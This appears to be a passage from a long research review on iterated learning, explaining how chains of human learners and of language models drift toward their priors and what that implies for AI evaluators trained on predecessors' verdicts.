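Smith suggests that learners might restore the original result if they allowed for their data coming from several people with different grammars. For evaluators, the equivalent would be to record which judge produced each verdict and let the next evaluator use that information. This wouldn't obviously be an improvement. If it did restore the original result, the population would go back to the prior, and H would lose the protection a large majority can give it.

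### Mixed priors

A chain might also contain models from different developers, with different defaults, and it may not settle at the average of their priors. Navarro and colleagues simulated chains of learners who each heard ten sentences and estimated how often a grammatical rule applied. Half had a strong prior against the rule and expected it in about 9% of sentences, while the other half had a weak prior in its favour and expected it in about 67%. The average expectation was 38%, but over 100,000 chains the rule appeared in only 27% of sentences.

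Both groups sampled from their posteriors, but the weakly biased learners adapted more, falling from 67% to 36% while the strongly biased ones rose only from 9% to 17.5%. A learner with a strong prior needs a lot of evidence to shift, and the data it passes on easily shift a learner with a weak prior.

In the grading example the effect has a simple formula. Suppose that each generation is equally likely to be an evaluator with prior p₁ on H or one with prior p₂. The long-run share of H is then

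(p₁S₁ + p₂S₂) / (S₁ + S₂)

where S is the measure of overlap from the discussion of the bottleneck, calculated separately for each prior. This is an average of the two priors in which each counts in proportion to its S. S is larger for more extreme priors because evaluators that hold them respond less to the labels they receive. With two labels and priors of 0.6 and 0.01, the plain average is 0.305 but the chain settles at about 0.16.

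Ferdinand and Zuidema reported a different result. They placed samplers with different priors in the same generation, and the population settled at the average of what each kind would have reached separately. Their learners pooled data instead of alternating within a single chain, which may matter, as may the strength of the priors. In the grading example with one evaluator per generation, priors of 0.2 and 0.5 give 0.34, close to their average of 0.35. A plain average can therefore be a good approximation when neither prior is extreme, but it would be risky to rely on it when one is.

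An extreme group can affect the end point even when it is less than half of the population. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (Josserand, Allassonnière-Tang and colleagues, 2021) simulated speakers in social networks of various sizes and shapes, with biased speakers in the minority. The biased speakers adapted to the others, but they also shifted the whole community's language towards their own preference.

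A team that alternates between developers to cancel out their models' quirks may therefore get a standard close to that of whichever model responds least to its training labels. This need not be bad. If that model has a prior of 0.99 on H and alternates with one whose prior is 0.2, the probability of H settles at about 0.77, well above the plain average of 0.595. Whether the result is good depends on which model responds least to its labels and what its prior favors. Two developers' models may also have similar defaults, in which case alternating between them changes little.

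Mixing different learners in the same chain may affect some criteria more than others. Navarro and colleagues also used a standard psychological model, one that isn't explicitly Bayesian, to simulate learners sorting eight items into two categories. Mixing three types of learner hardly changed how strongly each type preferred to group similar items together. But it almost erased the differences in how evenly they divided the items, and the average division became more uneven. The researchers write that they had not expected this contrast. For evaluators, this means that a mixed chain shown to preserve judgements of accuracy might still not preserve judgements of tone.

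### How far model defaults lie from human criteria

A chain that moves towards its learners' prior moves away from human criteria only where the prior differs from those criteria. They differ by construction in the grading example, but we can't use the theory of iterated learning to work out how far they differ in real evaluators.

There are good reasons to expect a small gap. A language model's prior reflects a vast amount of human writing, and developers train many models further on human feedback. Their defaults therefore very likely include much of what people value in a report, such as accuracy and answering the question. On those points, the prior favours what people value. If the prior on H were 0.8, a chain of samplers that started at M would reach H 80% of the time, and a chain of maximisers with two labels would reach it 95% of the time.

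The gap may also affect few outputs. Suppose one report in ten is accurate but gives no advice, and the standards agree on the rest. A chain of samplers that ends at its prior passes 26% of the reports without advice, where an H evaluator would pass 90%. The overall pass rate then falls by only about six percentage points. But if many of the affected reports go to doctors who have asked for findings without recommendations, the gap could make the evaluator useless to the people it serves.

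The case for a large gap starts with the biases already observed in model judges. Those that Ulurmak and Kurban review, such as favouring longer answers and answers from related models, are defaults that few people would endorse as criteria. Asgari and colleagues also found that a model reviewing a rubric without human labels moves it towards the model's own standard, which implies that the model's standard differed from the rubric's to begin with.

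The way people use rubrics adds to the concern, because a team has little reason to write down a criterion that every model already applies. It is more likely to specify what a model would otherwise get wrong, such as a house style, a legal requirement or an unusual view of what counts as an error. Such criteria are more likely than most human values to conflict with a model's default. They also tend to be specific to a small group, so a model trained on text and feedback from millions of people may reflect their average preferences fairly well and still be a poor match for the twelve editors whose judgement it is meant to reproduce.

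Some human criteria may be missing from the standards a model considers. Griffiths and Kalish note that learners consider only hypotheses with a positive prior probability. If editors reject reports for a reason that a model can't represent, the first evaluator will learn the nearest standard available to it, and no later evaluator can recover the editors' standard from the first evaluator's labels.

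A small gap can also be unsafe. If the default favours M by 55 to 45, samplers would leave H in place 45% of the time, but maximisers with two labels would reduce H's share to 5%. The loss of human criteria can therefore depend more on which standard the model ranks first than on how strongly the model prefers it.

The gap is probably small for general qualities such as relevance and readability, and much larger for the specific requirements that lead people to write rubrics. A single rubric may contain both, so average agreement between models and people could hide the items most at risk. Developers can look for these items before they build a chain by having new evaluators grade disputed kinds of output without the rubric and comparing the grades with those of the people concerned. For each item, they would need to know which standard the evaluator applies by default and how many labels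 it takes to change that.

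## What chains of human learners have shown

If people learn roughly as the theory assumes, the results of a chain should gradually stop depending on its starting point and come to match what the learners already expected. Testing this requires independent evidence of those expectations, which Bartlett lacked for his stories and pictures. Later researchers therefore chose small, artificial tasks on which people's biases were already well known. Their results are easier to interpret, but harder to apply to anything as complicated as grading.

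### Learning how two bars are related

In an experiment published in 2007, Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish asked people to learn how the height of one bar depended on the width of another. On each trial, a participant saw a horizontal bar and moved a slider to set the height of a vertical one, and a third bar then showed the correct height. After 50 such trials, the participant did 50 more without feedback, half of them with new widths. Those answers became the correct answers for the next participant. Participants didn't know that their answers would train someone else.

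The 288 participants, all undergraduates, formed 32 chains of nine. Eight chains started with each of four relations: a rising straight line (the wider one bar, the taller the other), a falling straight line, a U-shaped curve, and random pairs of widths and heights. Earlier studies had found that people need the least training to learn rising lines and tend to guess them before any training, so the researchers expected the chains to end with rising lines.

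Of the 32 chains, 28 reached a rising line, most of them within a few generations. Even chains that started from random pairs usually did so. Of the other four chains, three ended with a falling line and one had not settled on any pattern.

These exceptions don't contradict the theory, since some chains should be at the falling line at any given time if people consider it possible. But two of the eight chains that began with the falling line also ended with it, compared with one of the other 24. That could be chance, or the starting point could still have been influencing the chains after nine generations. The researchers wrote that they would need much more data to confirm that the chains had settled. Lewandowsky and colleagues later summarized the result less carefully, writing that chains from every starting relation reliably reached the rising line.

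### Choosing a species of amoeba

The same person can fill every step of a chain. *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning* (Griffiths, Christian and Kalish, 2006) used each participant's answers to generate the examples that the same participant saw later. The mathematics is the same as for a chain of different people, provided that participants judge each set of examples without drawing on their memory of earlier answers.

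The examples were drawings of amoebae whose nuclei were round or square, black or white, and large or small, which makes eight kinds. A species consisted of four of these kinds. Participants saw two members of a species and chose one of the 15 species that contained both. The computer then sampled two members of the chosen species for the next step of that chain. Each participant completed six chains of ten steps, each starting from a different type of species.

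In the simplest type, a single feature defines the species, as when all its members have black nuclei. Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people learn such categories most easily. Only six of the 70 possible species are of this type, but they came to dominate the chains whatever the starting point. The researchers estimated their combined prior probability at 0.69. The mix of species that people chose hardly changed after the first two or three steps.

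In a second experiment, participants saw three members instead of two, which left only five species to choose from. The estimated prior was similar, at 0.65 for the single-feature species, but convergence was much slower, and these species were still becoming more common after ten steps. This fits the theoretical result that a wider bottleneck slows samplers down without changing the distribution they converge to, although the chains stopped too early to confirm that distribution.

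A Bayesian model's predictions correlated with people's choices at 0.99 or higher in both experiments. This fit is less impressive because the researchers had estimated the model's prior from the same participants' choices. They also excluded 48 of the 117 participants in the first experiment because their answers looked random.

Unexpectedly, participants quite readily chose the type of species that earlier studies had found hardest to learn, in which any two members share exactly one feature. The researchers estimated that a species of this type had about six times the prior probability of the most favoured kind of species defined by a rule with an exception. Griffiths and colleagues suggest that the symmetry was easier to notice here because participants could see all the examples and options at once, whereas people in the earlier studies had to remember the examples.

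If they are right, a prior depends on how a task is presented as well as on who is doing it. An AI evaluator that reads its predecessor's verdicts in a prompt might then have different defaults from the same model trained on those verdicts. A developer who measures the defaults in one case can't assume they are the same in the other.

### Predicting everyday quantities

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish's 2009 experiment used quantities whose real distributions are mostly known, such as human life spans, film takings and pharaohs' reigns. A typical question asked how long a 39-year-old man could expect to live. If the participant answered 80, the computer picked a random age between 0 and 80, say 52, and later asked her about a man of that age. Each of the 35 participants answered 20 questions about each of eight quantities, in a mixed order. This produced 280 chains, each starting from one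 of five values.

By the fourth question at the latest, the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the starting value. This is weak evidence of convergence, since only about seven people began from each value and the statistical test was strict. Better evidence is that the last ten answers in each chain broadly resembled the real distributions across the six quantities analysed. For example, life spans clustered around a typical age, while most film takings were small and a few were enormous. However, the spread was wrong for film takings and pharaohs' reigns, and the shape was somewhat off for film running times and cake baking times.

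Lewandowsky and colleagues designed the mixed order partly to answer the objection that participants in earlier experiments might have drifted towards the easiest answer because they were tired. Tiredness would have pushed all eight chains the same way, but they moved towards quite different distributions at the same time.

The experiment also shows that a chain can lose its starting data and still produce fairly accurate answers. Participants received no feedback, so only their own knowledge kept those answers realistic.

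### Whether the learners are Bayesian

A common end point in these experiments shows only that the starting point stopped affecting the chains. Many processes would produce that, so it doesn't establish that people are Bayesian samplers. For example, people who simply repeated what they heard would also lose the first message, without doing any inference.

A chain supports the Bayesian account when its end point matches a separate estimate of the learners' prior. For the bars, that estimate was only a general finding about which relations are easy to learn. The everyday quantities allow a more exact comparison, but it depends on people's expectations matching the real distributions.

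Even a close match doesn't rule out other explanations. Lewandowsky and colleagues tested one in which people remember a few cases and answer with the smallest one above the number in the question. Someone who remembers people dying at 40, 80 and 84 would predict that a 50-year-old will live to 80. In a chain, such a person would soon start to give the same answer to every question, but most participants didn't. For film takings, the later predictions of all but one of the 35 participants still rose with the figure in the question. This is evidence against people relying on a small, fixed set of memories. But the researchers acknowledge that someone who had many memories and recalled a different few each time could behave just like a Bayesian sampler.

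They also point out that no one can observe people's priors separately from how they choose their answers. A sampler with a strong preference and a maximiser with a slight one can produce the same end point. So the 28 chains that ended with a rising line don't imply that people gave rising lines a prior probability of 28 in 32.

### Languages that become easier to learn

None of these tasks involved anything that people might want to use afterwards. In *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008) ran chains in which people learned an invented language. They contrast their experiment with an earlier study in which chimpanzees and children passed on one of two ways to open a puzzle box. In chains of up to ten individuals, the last one still used the technique that the first had seen. Those learners had little to infer because there were only two techniques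 and each was easy to observe, whereas a language leaves far more to infer.

The language had a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a black, blue or red square, circle or triangle that moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start of each chain, the words were random strings of two to four syllables. A participant studied 14 of the pictures with their words and then typed a word for all 27. Those 27 words became the language for the next participant, who saw a new random selection of about half of them. Participants believed they were learning an alien language and tried to reproduce it accurately. None guessed the words came from another participant.

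The researchers ran four chains of ten people, and the languages became much easier to learn. The average difference between a participant's words and her predecessor's fell by about 0.75 from the start to the end of the chains, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). Some later participants reproduced all 27 words perfectly, including the words for pictures they had not studied.

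They could do so because the languages had lost most of their words. By the eighth generation of one chain, everything that moved horizontally was called "tuge" and everything that spiralled was called "poi", while bouncing objects had a different word for each shape. A learner who noticed these rules could name every picture. But the language no longer distinguished a red square from a blue one, and all four chains eventually lost their colour distinctions.

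Checking whether each evaluator in a chain agrees with the last can be misleading, since agreement can improve because the standard is getting cruder. For example, an evaluator that passes every long report and fails every short one is very easy to imitate, so a chain that reached this standard would look stable.

Later participants didn't necessarily see the loss as a defect. One remarked that "color is not important to these aliens". She had no way of knowing that the first language had separate words for each colour. A successor evaluator that never sees its predecessor apply a criterion could just as reasonably conclude that the criterion doesn't matter.

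### Pressure to be useful

The languages in these chains were under pressure to be learnable, since words were more likely to last if a new learner could reconstruct them from a limited sample. They were under almost no pressure to be useful, because nobody had to use the words to tell another person which picture they meant. A language with two words therefore lasted at least as well as one with 27.

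Kirby and colleagues ran four more chains with one change. If a participant used the same word for several pictures, the researchers kept only one of those pictures, chosen at random, in the next participant's training data. The participants did not know about this filter. The table gives the number of different words in each chain.

| Chain | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
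|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, 1 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Unfiltered, 2 | 27 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| Unfiltered, 3 | 27 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Unfiltered, 4 | 27 | 23 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Filtered, 1 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
| Filtered, 2 | 27 | 26 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Filtered, 3 | 27 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Filtered, 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 23 |

The filtered languages also became easier to learn, though by less. The average difference between neighbours fell by about 0.43. The languages became easier because their words developed meaningful parts. In one chain, every word except "renana", for a bouncing red circle, came to combine a piece for the colour, a piece for the shape and a piece for the motion. A learner could then work out words she had never seen without having to merge any of them.

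The participants in both experiments were university students with no background in linguistics. If the end point depended only on what learners bring with them, the two sets of chains should have ended in much the same place, but the filter led them to different ones.

Eight chains are too few to show exactly where such languages settle, and the number of words in the filtered chains was still going up and down at the end. All eight started from random words, so they don't show whether a language that already had structured words would have kept them, or whether a language with one word for everything would have gained more words under the filter.

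The filter could have this effect because the learners treated the remaining words as if nothing had been removed. The proof that a chain ends at its prior assumes that learners know how likely their data are under each hypothesis, which fails when someone removes part of the data without telling them. In the grading example, suppose that a check deletes half of the wrongful fails on accurate reports without advice, and that each successor sees two of the remaining labels. With a prior of 0.2 for the human standard, H, a chain of samplers that don't know about the check spends about 43% of its time at H instead of 20%. If the successors knew exactly how the check worked and allowed for it, the figure would return to 20%.

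The direction of the effect depends on what the check counts as useful. If the people who run it prefer reports with advice and delete half of the passes instead, H falls to about 8%. A pressure to be useful can therefore move a chain further from human criteria if usefulness is judged by the wrong people or with a poor measure.

The filter kept the languages able to tell many of the pictures apart, but a new system replaced the original words. Similarly, if developers require only that each evaluator spread its scores widely enough that some reports pass and others fail, the chain might keep making distinctions quite different from the ones people care about.

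Removing ambiguous words is an artificial substitute for communication. In *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013) instead simulated pairs of speakers communicating in a language with four meanings. The simulated learners had a prior that favoured languages with short descriptions. A language with a single word for everything was the simplest, followed by one whose words had meaningful parts, and then one with four arbitrary words. Every run began with four arbitrary words.

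In some runs, a new pair learned from 20 examples of the previous pair's speech at every generation, while in others the same pair kept talking. The researchers could also make speakers avoid ambiguity, so that a speaker used the correct word about 70% of the time, instead of 95%, if that word also fitted one other meaning under discussion.

When new pairs kept replacing the old ones and nobody avoided ambiguity, languages with one word for everything became dominant, even more common than the prior implied. When the same pair kept talking and avoided ambiguity, the arbitrary words survived. Words with meaningful parts became dominant only when new learners kept arriving and speakers avoided ambiguity.

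Smith and colleagues see the same pattern in experiments where people communicate by drawing. Two people who play repeatedly develop a separate arbitrary symbol for each concept. In chains where each new pair first watched the previous pair's drawings, the drawings came to share parts, such as an element for teaching in the drawings for both "teacher" and "school". In 2015, Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith reported a similar result for invented languages, which kept useful structure only when people both passed them on to new learners and used them to communicate. Other researchers have since tested the same distinction in language models retrained on one another's output.

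Many rubric criteria are more like the arbitrary words than the structured ones. For example, a rule that a report must give dates in a particular format doesn't follow from any general idea of a good report, so a successor that sees no example of it can't work it out. In the simulation, arbitrary words lasted when the same speakers kept using them. A team with many such rules may therefore do better to keep one evaluator than to keep training replacements from its verdicts.

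## What language models do when they pass text or estimates along a chain

The simplest chains of language models use a model that isn't trained between steps. A program sends the model a prompt, puts its answer into the next prompt, and starts each call with no memory of earlier ones. Any consistent direction in the drift therefore comes from the model's existing tendencies and from the task. Some of these chains carry an estimate, such as the age at which a man will die, and others carry a piece of text.

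### Measuring a model's prior

Because a chain of samplers ends at its prior, a chain can help show what a model expects when it has little evidence. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, tried this on GPT-4 with tasks that psychologists had already given to people. For the six everyday quantities that Lewandowsky and colleagues had analysed, such as life spans, they used the same procedure, in which each answer sets the upper limit for the next random question. They ran 100 chains of 12 steps, with the model's temperature at 1. (Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance enters into the choice of each word.)

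GPT-4's most common answers matched people's for all six quantities, but the full distributions sometimes differed, especially for the reigns of pharaohs. People overestimate how long pharaohs reigned because they have modern life spans in mind, and GPT-4's answers were more realistic. A chain of models can therefore move away from human judgement and become more accurate.

In another task, about cause and effect, GPT-4 was given the number of DNA fragments that had a gene switched on, out of 16 exposed to a protein and 16 not exposed. It then estimated how strongly the protein and the background conditions each affected the gene. The chains ended with distributions that looked like people's, but Zhu and Griffiths had to compare them by eye because the human results were available only as published graphs.

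They also checked whether the distribution from the chains could predict GPT-4's answers to new questions of the same kind. The predictions of a Bayesian model that used this distribution as its prior correlated with those answers at 0.86 for proteins that switch the gene on and 0.79 for proteins that switch it off. With a flat prior, the correlations were 0.85 and 0.72, though the typical error for proteins that switch the gene off was slightly smaller. These results are only modest evidence that the chains had found GPT-4's prior.

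Zhu and Griffiths then used the method where no human prior was available for comparison. For example, they gave GPT-4 a year for the arrival of human-level AI and asked when superhuman AI would follow. The median answer at the end of the chains was 2042. This figure is hard to interpret because the method works only if GPT-4 samples its answers from its posterior, which Zhu and Griffiths call their key assumption.

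### Models that don't sample

One of their results shows why the assumption matters. They told GPT-4 how many of ten coin flips had landed heads and asked it to predict the number of heads in 100 more. A program used the predicted proportion to simulate ten flips for the next step. By the end of the chain, most estimates were near 0% or 100% heads. If this were GPT-4's prior, it would assign most of its probability to coins that land on the same side nearly every time.

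*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* offers an explanation that doesn't involve a prior. Suppose the model simply repeats the proportion it sees, so that it answers 70 after seeing seven heads out of ten. The program's next ten flips might include six heads or eight, so the estimate wanders from step to step. Eventually, ten flips all land on the same side. The model then answers 0 or 100, every later flip comes out the same way, and the estimate never changes again.

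The expected number of heads stays the same from one step to the next, so a chain that starts with seven heads out of ten has a 70% chance of ending with all heads and a 30% chance of ending with none. Zhu and Griffiths started their chains from coins with a 30%, 50% or 70% chance of heads. These chances average 50%, so a model that only repeated proportions would also have produced two peaks of similar height.

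As a simple test, the paper proposes running chains from different starting values. A sampler's chains should end with the same distribution each time, while the end point of a model that repeats proportions depends on the start. At temperature 1, GPT-4o-mini's chains closely followed the formula for repeating proportions. Chains of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku gathered around 50% heads from every start, and those of Llama 3.1 70B leaned towards low numbers of heads.

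GPT-4o's chains nearly always ended at 100% heads, whatever the starting value. The model avoided predicting zero heads, so a chain could move away from 0% but not from 100%. Because this avoidance of a single answer caused the result, the end point alone doesn't show that GPT-4o treats coins as certain to land heads. A judge that avoids the lowest mark on its scale could bias a chain of scores in a similar way.

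The same model can also behave differently on different tasks. On the life span task, every model's chains, including GPT-4o-mini's, reached similar distributions from every start. Simply fitting the data would make no sense here, because the estimate that best fits a man's current age is that he will die at that age.

The paper didn't test GPT-4 itself, so repeated proportions are only a possible explanation of Zhu and Griffiths's coin result. Its test also has a gap, because a chain that reaches the same end from every start may still not end at the prior. In the grading example with two labels, maximisers lose all trace of their starting standard but settle at 5% for the human standard, when their prior is 20%. A developer who uses a chain to find a judge's default strictness should start it from several levels and compare the result with the grades the judge gives when it has no examples.

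### Rewriting a text fifty times

When a chain carries text, the model usually has instructions to rewrite or extend what it receives. Acerbi and Stubbersfield published an early experiment of this kind in 2023, *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*. According to Perez and colleagues, who later built on it, the models shared several human biases in what they kept and added, including biases towards gender stereotypes and towards negative, social or threat-related information.

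Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024), in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, measured how text changes along such chains. They gave six models 20 texts written by people: ten news articles, five scientific abstracts and five social media comments. Each chain had one of three tasks: rephrase the text without changing its meaning, write something new inspired by it, or continue it. Each output became the next input, with the same instruction, for 50 steps. They ran five chains for every combination of model, text and task, or 1,800 in total.

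One of the texts was an angry comment to someone who had mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After GPT-3.5 rephrased it 50 times, it had become a firm but fairly civil note ending a friendship. When the task was to take inspiration from the text, the chain ended with a short essay about authentic relationships. When the task was to continue it, the chain ended with a tribute to a friend who had died.

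At every step, the researchers measured four properties of the text. Toxicity was a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of the probability that the text was rude or disrespectful. Positivity ran from −1 to 1, difficulty was an estimate of the years of schooling a reader would need, and length was the number of characters. For each model, task and property, they then fitted a straight line relating the value at the end of a chain to the value at the start:

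final value = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept and s is the slope. If s is 0, the initial value makes no difference to the expected final value. If s is between −1 and 1, applying the line again and again leads to a fixed point, which is a value that the line leaves unchanged. Setting both values to x and solving x = I + sx gives

x = I / (1 − s)

Perez and colleagues call this the position of the attractor. Its strength is 1 − |s|, where |s| is the absolute value of the slope.

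Suppose that I is 0.12 and s is 0.4 for toxicity. The attractor's position is then 0.12 / 0.6 = 0.2, and its strength is 0.6. A text that starts at 0.9 should end the chain at 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.48. If that output started another chain of 50 steps, it should end at 0.12 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.312. A third chain would bring it to about 0.245. Each chain removes 60% of the remaining distance to 0.2. A text that starts below the attractor rises towards it, for example from 0.1 to 0.16 over one chain.

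All 72 combinations of model, task and property had a slope that leads to a fixed point. This doesn't by itself show that the texts converged, because strength measures only how little the average result depends on the start. If 50 rewrites scattered the texts at random across the whole scale, the slope s would be 0 and the attractor would have the maximum strength of 1, even though the texts had not gathered anywhere. Positivity scores in both Llama models' chains ended up with two peaks, and a straight line could put the attractor between them, where there are few texts. The attractor for toxicity is more convincing because the scores quickly gathered in a narrow peak near zero.

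### What makes the pull stronger

The attractors were strongest when models continued a text and weakest when they rephrased it. The researchers estimated that continuing a text rather than rephrasing it raised the strength by 0.22 to 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. To test whether the model's freedom to change the text explained this, they asked Llama 3 8B to make changes that ranged from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom led to stronger attractors for every property except length, which the instruction didn't really restrict. This suggests that telling a model to improve a set of criteria would cause more drift than telling it to copy them with small corrections.

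Toxicity had stronger attractors than the other three properties, exceeding the strength for length by 0.24 to 0.47. Developers train models to avoid toxic language, and the researchers compared two models before and after such training. The trained versions had a stronger attractor for toxicity and a weaker one for difficulty. Training also shifted the attractors toward shorter and more difficult text. Developers can therefore change where a chain goes, even through training they intended for single answers.

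When the task was to take inspiration from a text, Mistral 7B's output was less toxic than Llama 3 8B's after one step, but after nine steps Llama's was much less toxic than Mistral's. A developer who chose between them after seeing one rewrite might therefore choose the wrong model for a long chain. When the two models alternated in a chain, the attractor was often, but not always, between their separate attractors.

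Some changes were too sudden to fit a straight line. In one chain, Mistral 7B was continuing a text about making xiangqi, a Chinese board game, more accessible. It produced 12 hashtags at one step and 283 at the next, and by step 45 the text was almost all hashtags. The researchers removed such hashtags from their main analysis. In an evaluator, a failure like this would be easy to notice, unlike a gradual change in tone.

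### Why a fixed point need not be a prior

Perez and colleagues avoid using the word "prior" for the places where their chains end. The Bayesian theory concerns learners who infer a hypothesis from data, but a model that rephrases a story has the whole story in its prompt and need not infer anything. They also doubt that language models have priors the way people do. Their method requires only a property they can measure at both ends of a chain.

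In the grading example with two labels per generation, samplers that start at the human standard, H, keep it with probability 0.808, and those that start at the models' standard, M, switch to H with probability 0.048. A line through these two points has an intercept of 0.048 and a slope of 0.76, so its fixed point is 0.048 / (1 − 0.76) = 0.20, which is the prior. For maximisers, the same calculation gives 0.05, although the prior is still 0.20. The formula correctly predicts where both chains settle, but this reveals the learners' prior only for samplers.

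A fixed point also depends on both the model and the task. For example, the attractor for positivity was higher when models took inspiration from a text or continued it than when they rephrased it. Any claim about the tone a model tends toward should therefore specify the task. Developers may not need to know the prior if they only want to predict a particular chain, but a fixed point for rephrasing gives them no firm basis for predicting how the same model will behave as a judge.

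### How facts get lost

A text can keep its tone and length while its content changes greatly. Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, had models translate English documents into another language and back 100 times. In one chain through Thai, Llama 3.1 8B started with a report that a lorry driver had been fined because his load of slabs fell off and wrecked a car worth £50,000. In the version from the tenth round, a bus was fined. In the version from the hundredth, a small car received $50,000 in compensation after an explosion and a collision with a rock.

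The researchers used another model to check how many of the original facts remained. On average, news articles lost facts four to six times as fast through Thai as through French, depending on the model. The most complicated chains alternated between two models and passed through French, Thai, Chinese and German in each round. Only about 5% of the facts survived ten of these rounds. When translating through French, two models together did worse than either model alone, but through Thai their result fell between those of the two models.

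Mohamed and colleagues found that a stricter translation prompt and a lower temperature each reduced the damage. With the temperature near zero, the text lost some facts in the first two rounds and then stabilised, while at 1 it kept getting worse. However, they tested temperature on only 30 articles and only with French, the language that caused the least damage. All their translation models were small, with seven to nine billion parameters.

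Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, help explain why low temperature has this effect. They asked models to rephrase each of 450 opening sentences from books, film scripts and news articles 50 times in succession. When the model always took the most probable next word, most chains soon began repeating one sentence or cycling through a few. Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". When the models chose words partly at random, the chains produced many more distinct sentences.

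Such a cycle is like a sink in the theory of iterated learning, because a chain that enters it never leaves. Chains that start from different texts can enter different cycles, so the original text continues to matter and, as Geng and colleagues point out, convergence to a single distribution isn't guaranteed. Low temperature can preserve content by locking a chain into a cycle early, but it also preserves early mistakes. Geng and colleagues' count of different sentences includes trivial variations, so new wording doesn't always mean that meaning was lost.

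Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, but similar problems have appeared in chains that include newer ones. Geng and colleagues alternated a recent model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, with GPT-4o-mini, and some sentences still recurred. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, used Gemini 3.0 Flash throughout. They gave it an invented 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. An average of 8.8 of the 26 facts and other details remained after 100 steps. Most of the loss happened in the first 20 steps, after which the number stayed at about nine.

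Names, places and sums of money tended to survive, while survey percentages, quotations and expressions of doubt disappeared quickly. In the other experiments, texts that began with different levels of certainty all moved towards moderate confidence, and strong arguments survived while weaker but valid ones dropped out.

The instruction probably explains part of this, because a request for "the important parts" can lead the model to leave things out. All the chains in the library experiment started from the same article, so we can't tell whether different articles would lose the same kinds of detail. Neither of the 2026 papers repeats Perez and colleagues' measurements, so it's still unclear whether newer models have attractors in the same places. But the papers show that a more recent model can still lose two thirds of a short article, and that the loss can follow a clear pattern.

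### Pictures and captions

The drift can go much further when a chain translates between words and pictures. Hintze, Proschinger Åström and Schossau (2025), in *Autonomous language-image generation loops converge to generic visual motifs*, connected an image generator to a model that describes images. The generator drew a picture from a short text, the model described it in at most 50 words, and the generator drew a new picture from the description. The researchers ran 100 starting texts for 100 rounds at each of seven temperatures.

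One chain began with a prime minister studying strategy documents during a fragile peace deal, passed through pictures of people reading in a library, and ended with a luxurious red room. The researchers sorted the results of all 700 chains into 12 groups, such as stormy lighthouses, gothic cathedrals and city streets at night. They call the style "visual elevator music". They suspect it reflects the photographs in the models' training data, but they didn't vary that data to test this.

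The count of 12 groups is uncertain because the researchers used a clustering method that puts every result into some group, however poorly it fits. One group covers both landscapes and animals. When they analysed each temperature separately, they found about 15 to 20 groups. They take the lower number for the combined results as a sign that the chains shared the same end points, but it could also mean that the method isn't very precise. The pictures are better evidence of shared end points, because the same few scenes recur among chains that started from very different texts.

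Lowering the temperature of the describing model hardly reduced the drift. On a scale where 0 means that two descriptions have the same meaning, the average distance from the start was about 0.85 at the lowest temperatures and 0.87 at the highest. The result for translation through French was quite different, probably because a translation can carry nearly everything in the original, while a 50-word caption has to leave out most of a picture. The next generator then fills in the rest from its own defaults. The researchers wanted to test longer captions but found that their distance measure couldn't fairly compare captions of different lengths.

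They also tried 16 pairs of describing model and image generator. The choice of describing model explained about 14% of the variation in how much the content changed from step to step, while the choice of image generator explained only 0.2%. The describing model decided what to mention, and an evaluator in a chain makes a similar choice whenever it summarises its reasons for the next one.

Milton reports in *Asked to generate diverse pictures, describe them, then reproduce them, AIs veer* that some longer runs kept one theme for several hundred rounds and then suddenly switched to another. A developer who stopped such a chain after 200 rounds could wrongly conclude that it had settled permanently.

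### From text to judgement

No model in these chains passed on a verdict about whether something was good. A model that turns an insult into a polite note shows which words it tends to write, but it may apply a different standard to text by someone else and still grade insults exactly as its instructions require. Falling toxicity in a chain of rewrites is therefore weak evidence that a chain of judges would become stricter about toxicity.

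Chains of estimates are closer than chains of text to an evaluator learning from its predecessor's verdicts, because the model has to infer something from a small sample. But their results vary so much with the model and the task that assuming a particular judge is a sampler would be unwise. Coin flips and life spans are also much simpler than a standard for grading reports, and they have a known rule for generating the data, which nobody has for a real judge's verdicts.

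Text drift is more directly relevant when one evaluator writes down criteria for the next, since a rubric is a text. Suppose a report fails under a rubric if it has fewer than three sources, unless the client supplied the data. If the rubric changes as the library article did, it is more likely to lose the exception than to stop covering sources. That loss may not affect any grades, because some judges would make the exception anyway. Changing "should" to "must", however, hardly alters the text and could cause many more reports to fail. The similarity between two rubrics is therefore a poor measure of how much the grading standard has changed.

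People who read only the final version may not notice the problem. Ghafouri and Ferrara asked participants to read either original texts or texts that had passed through 100 steps. Participants found the transmitted texts more credible and polished but less balanced, and remembered fewer facts from them correctly. If the same is true of rubrics, a reviewer who sees only the latest version could approve it because it reads well. She would be more likely to notice a missing exception if she compared it with the original.

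Researchers could use Perez and colleagues' formula to study judgement by measuring verdicts instead of wording. They would start chains from rubrics that range from lenient to strict, and have the first and last evaluators in each chain grade the same reports. If I were 0.12 and s were 0.4, a rubric that passed 90% of the reports at the start would pass 48% at the end, and one that passed 10% would pass 16%. The pass rate could stay the same while different reports passed, so the researchers would need to compare the first and last verdicts on each report, both with each other and with the verdicts of the people whose criteria the rubrics express.

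## Chains in which each model is trained on its predecessor's output

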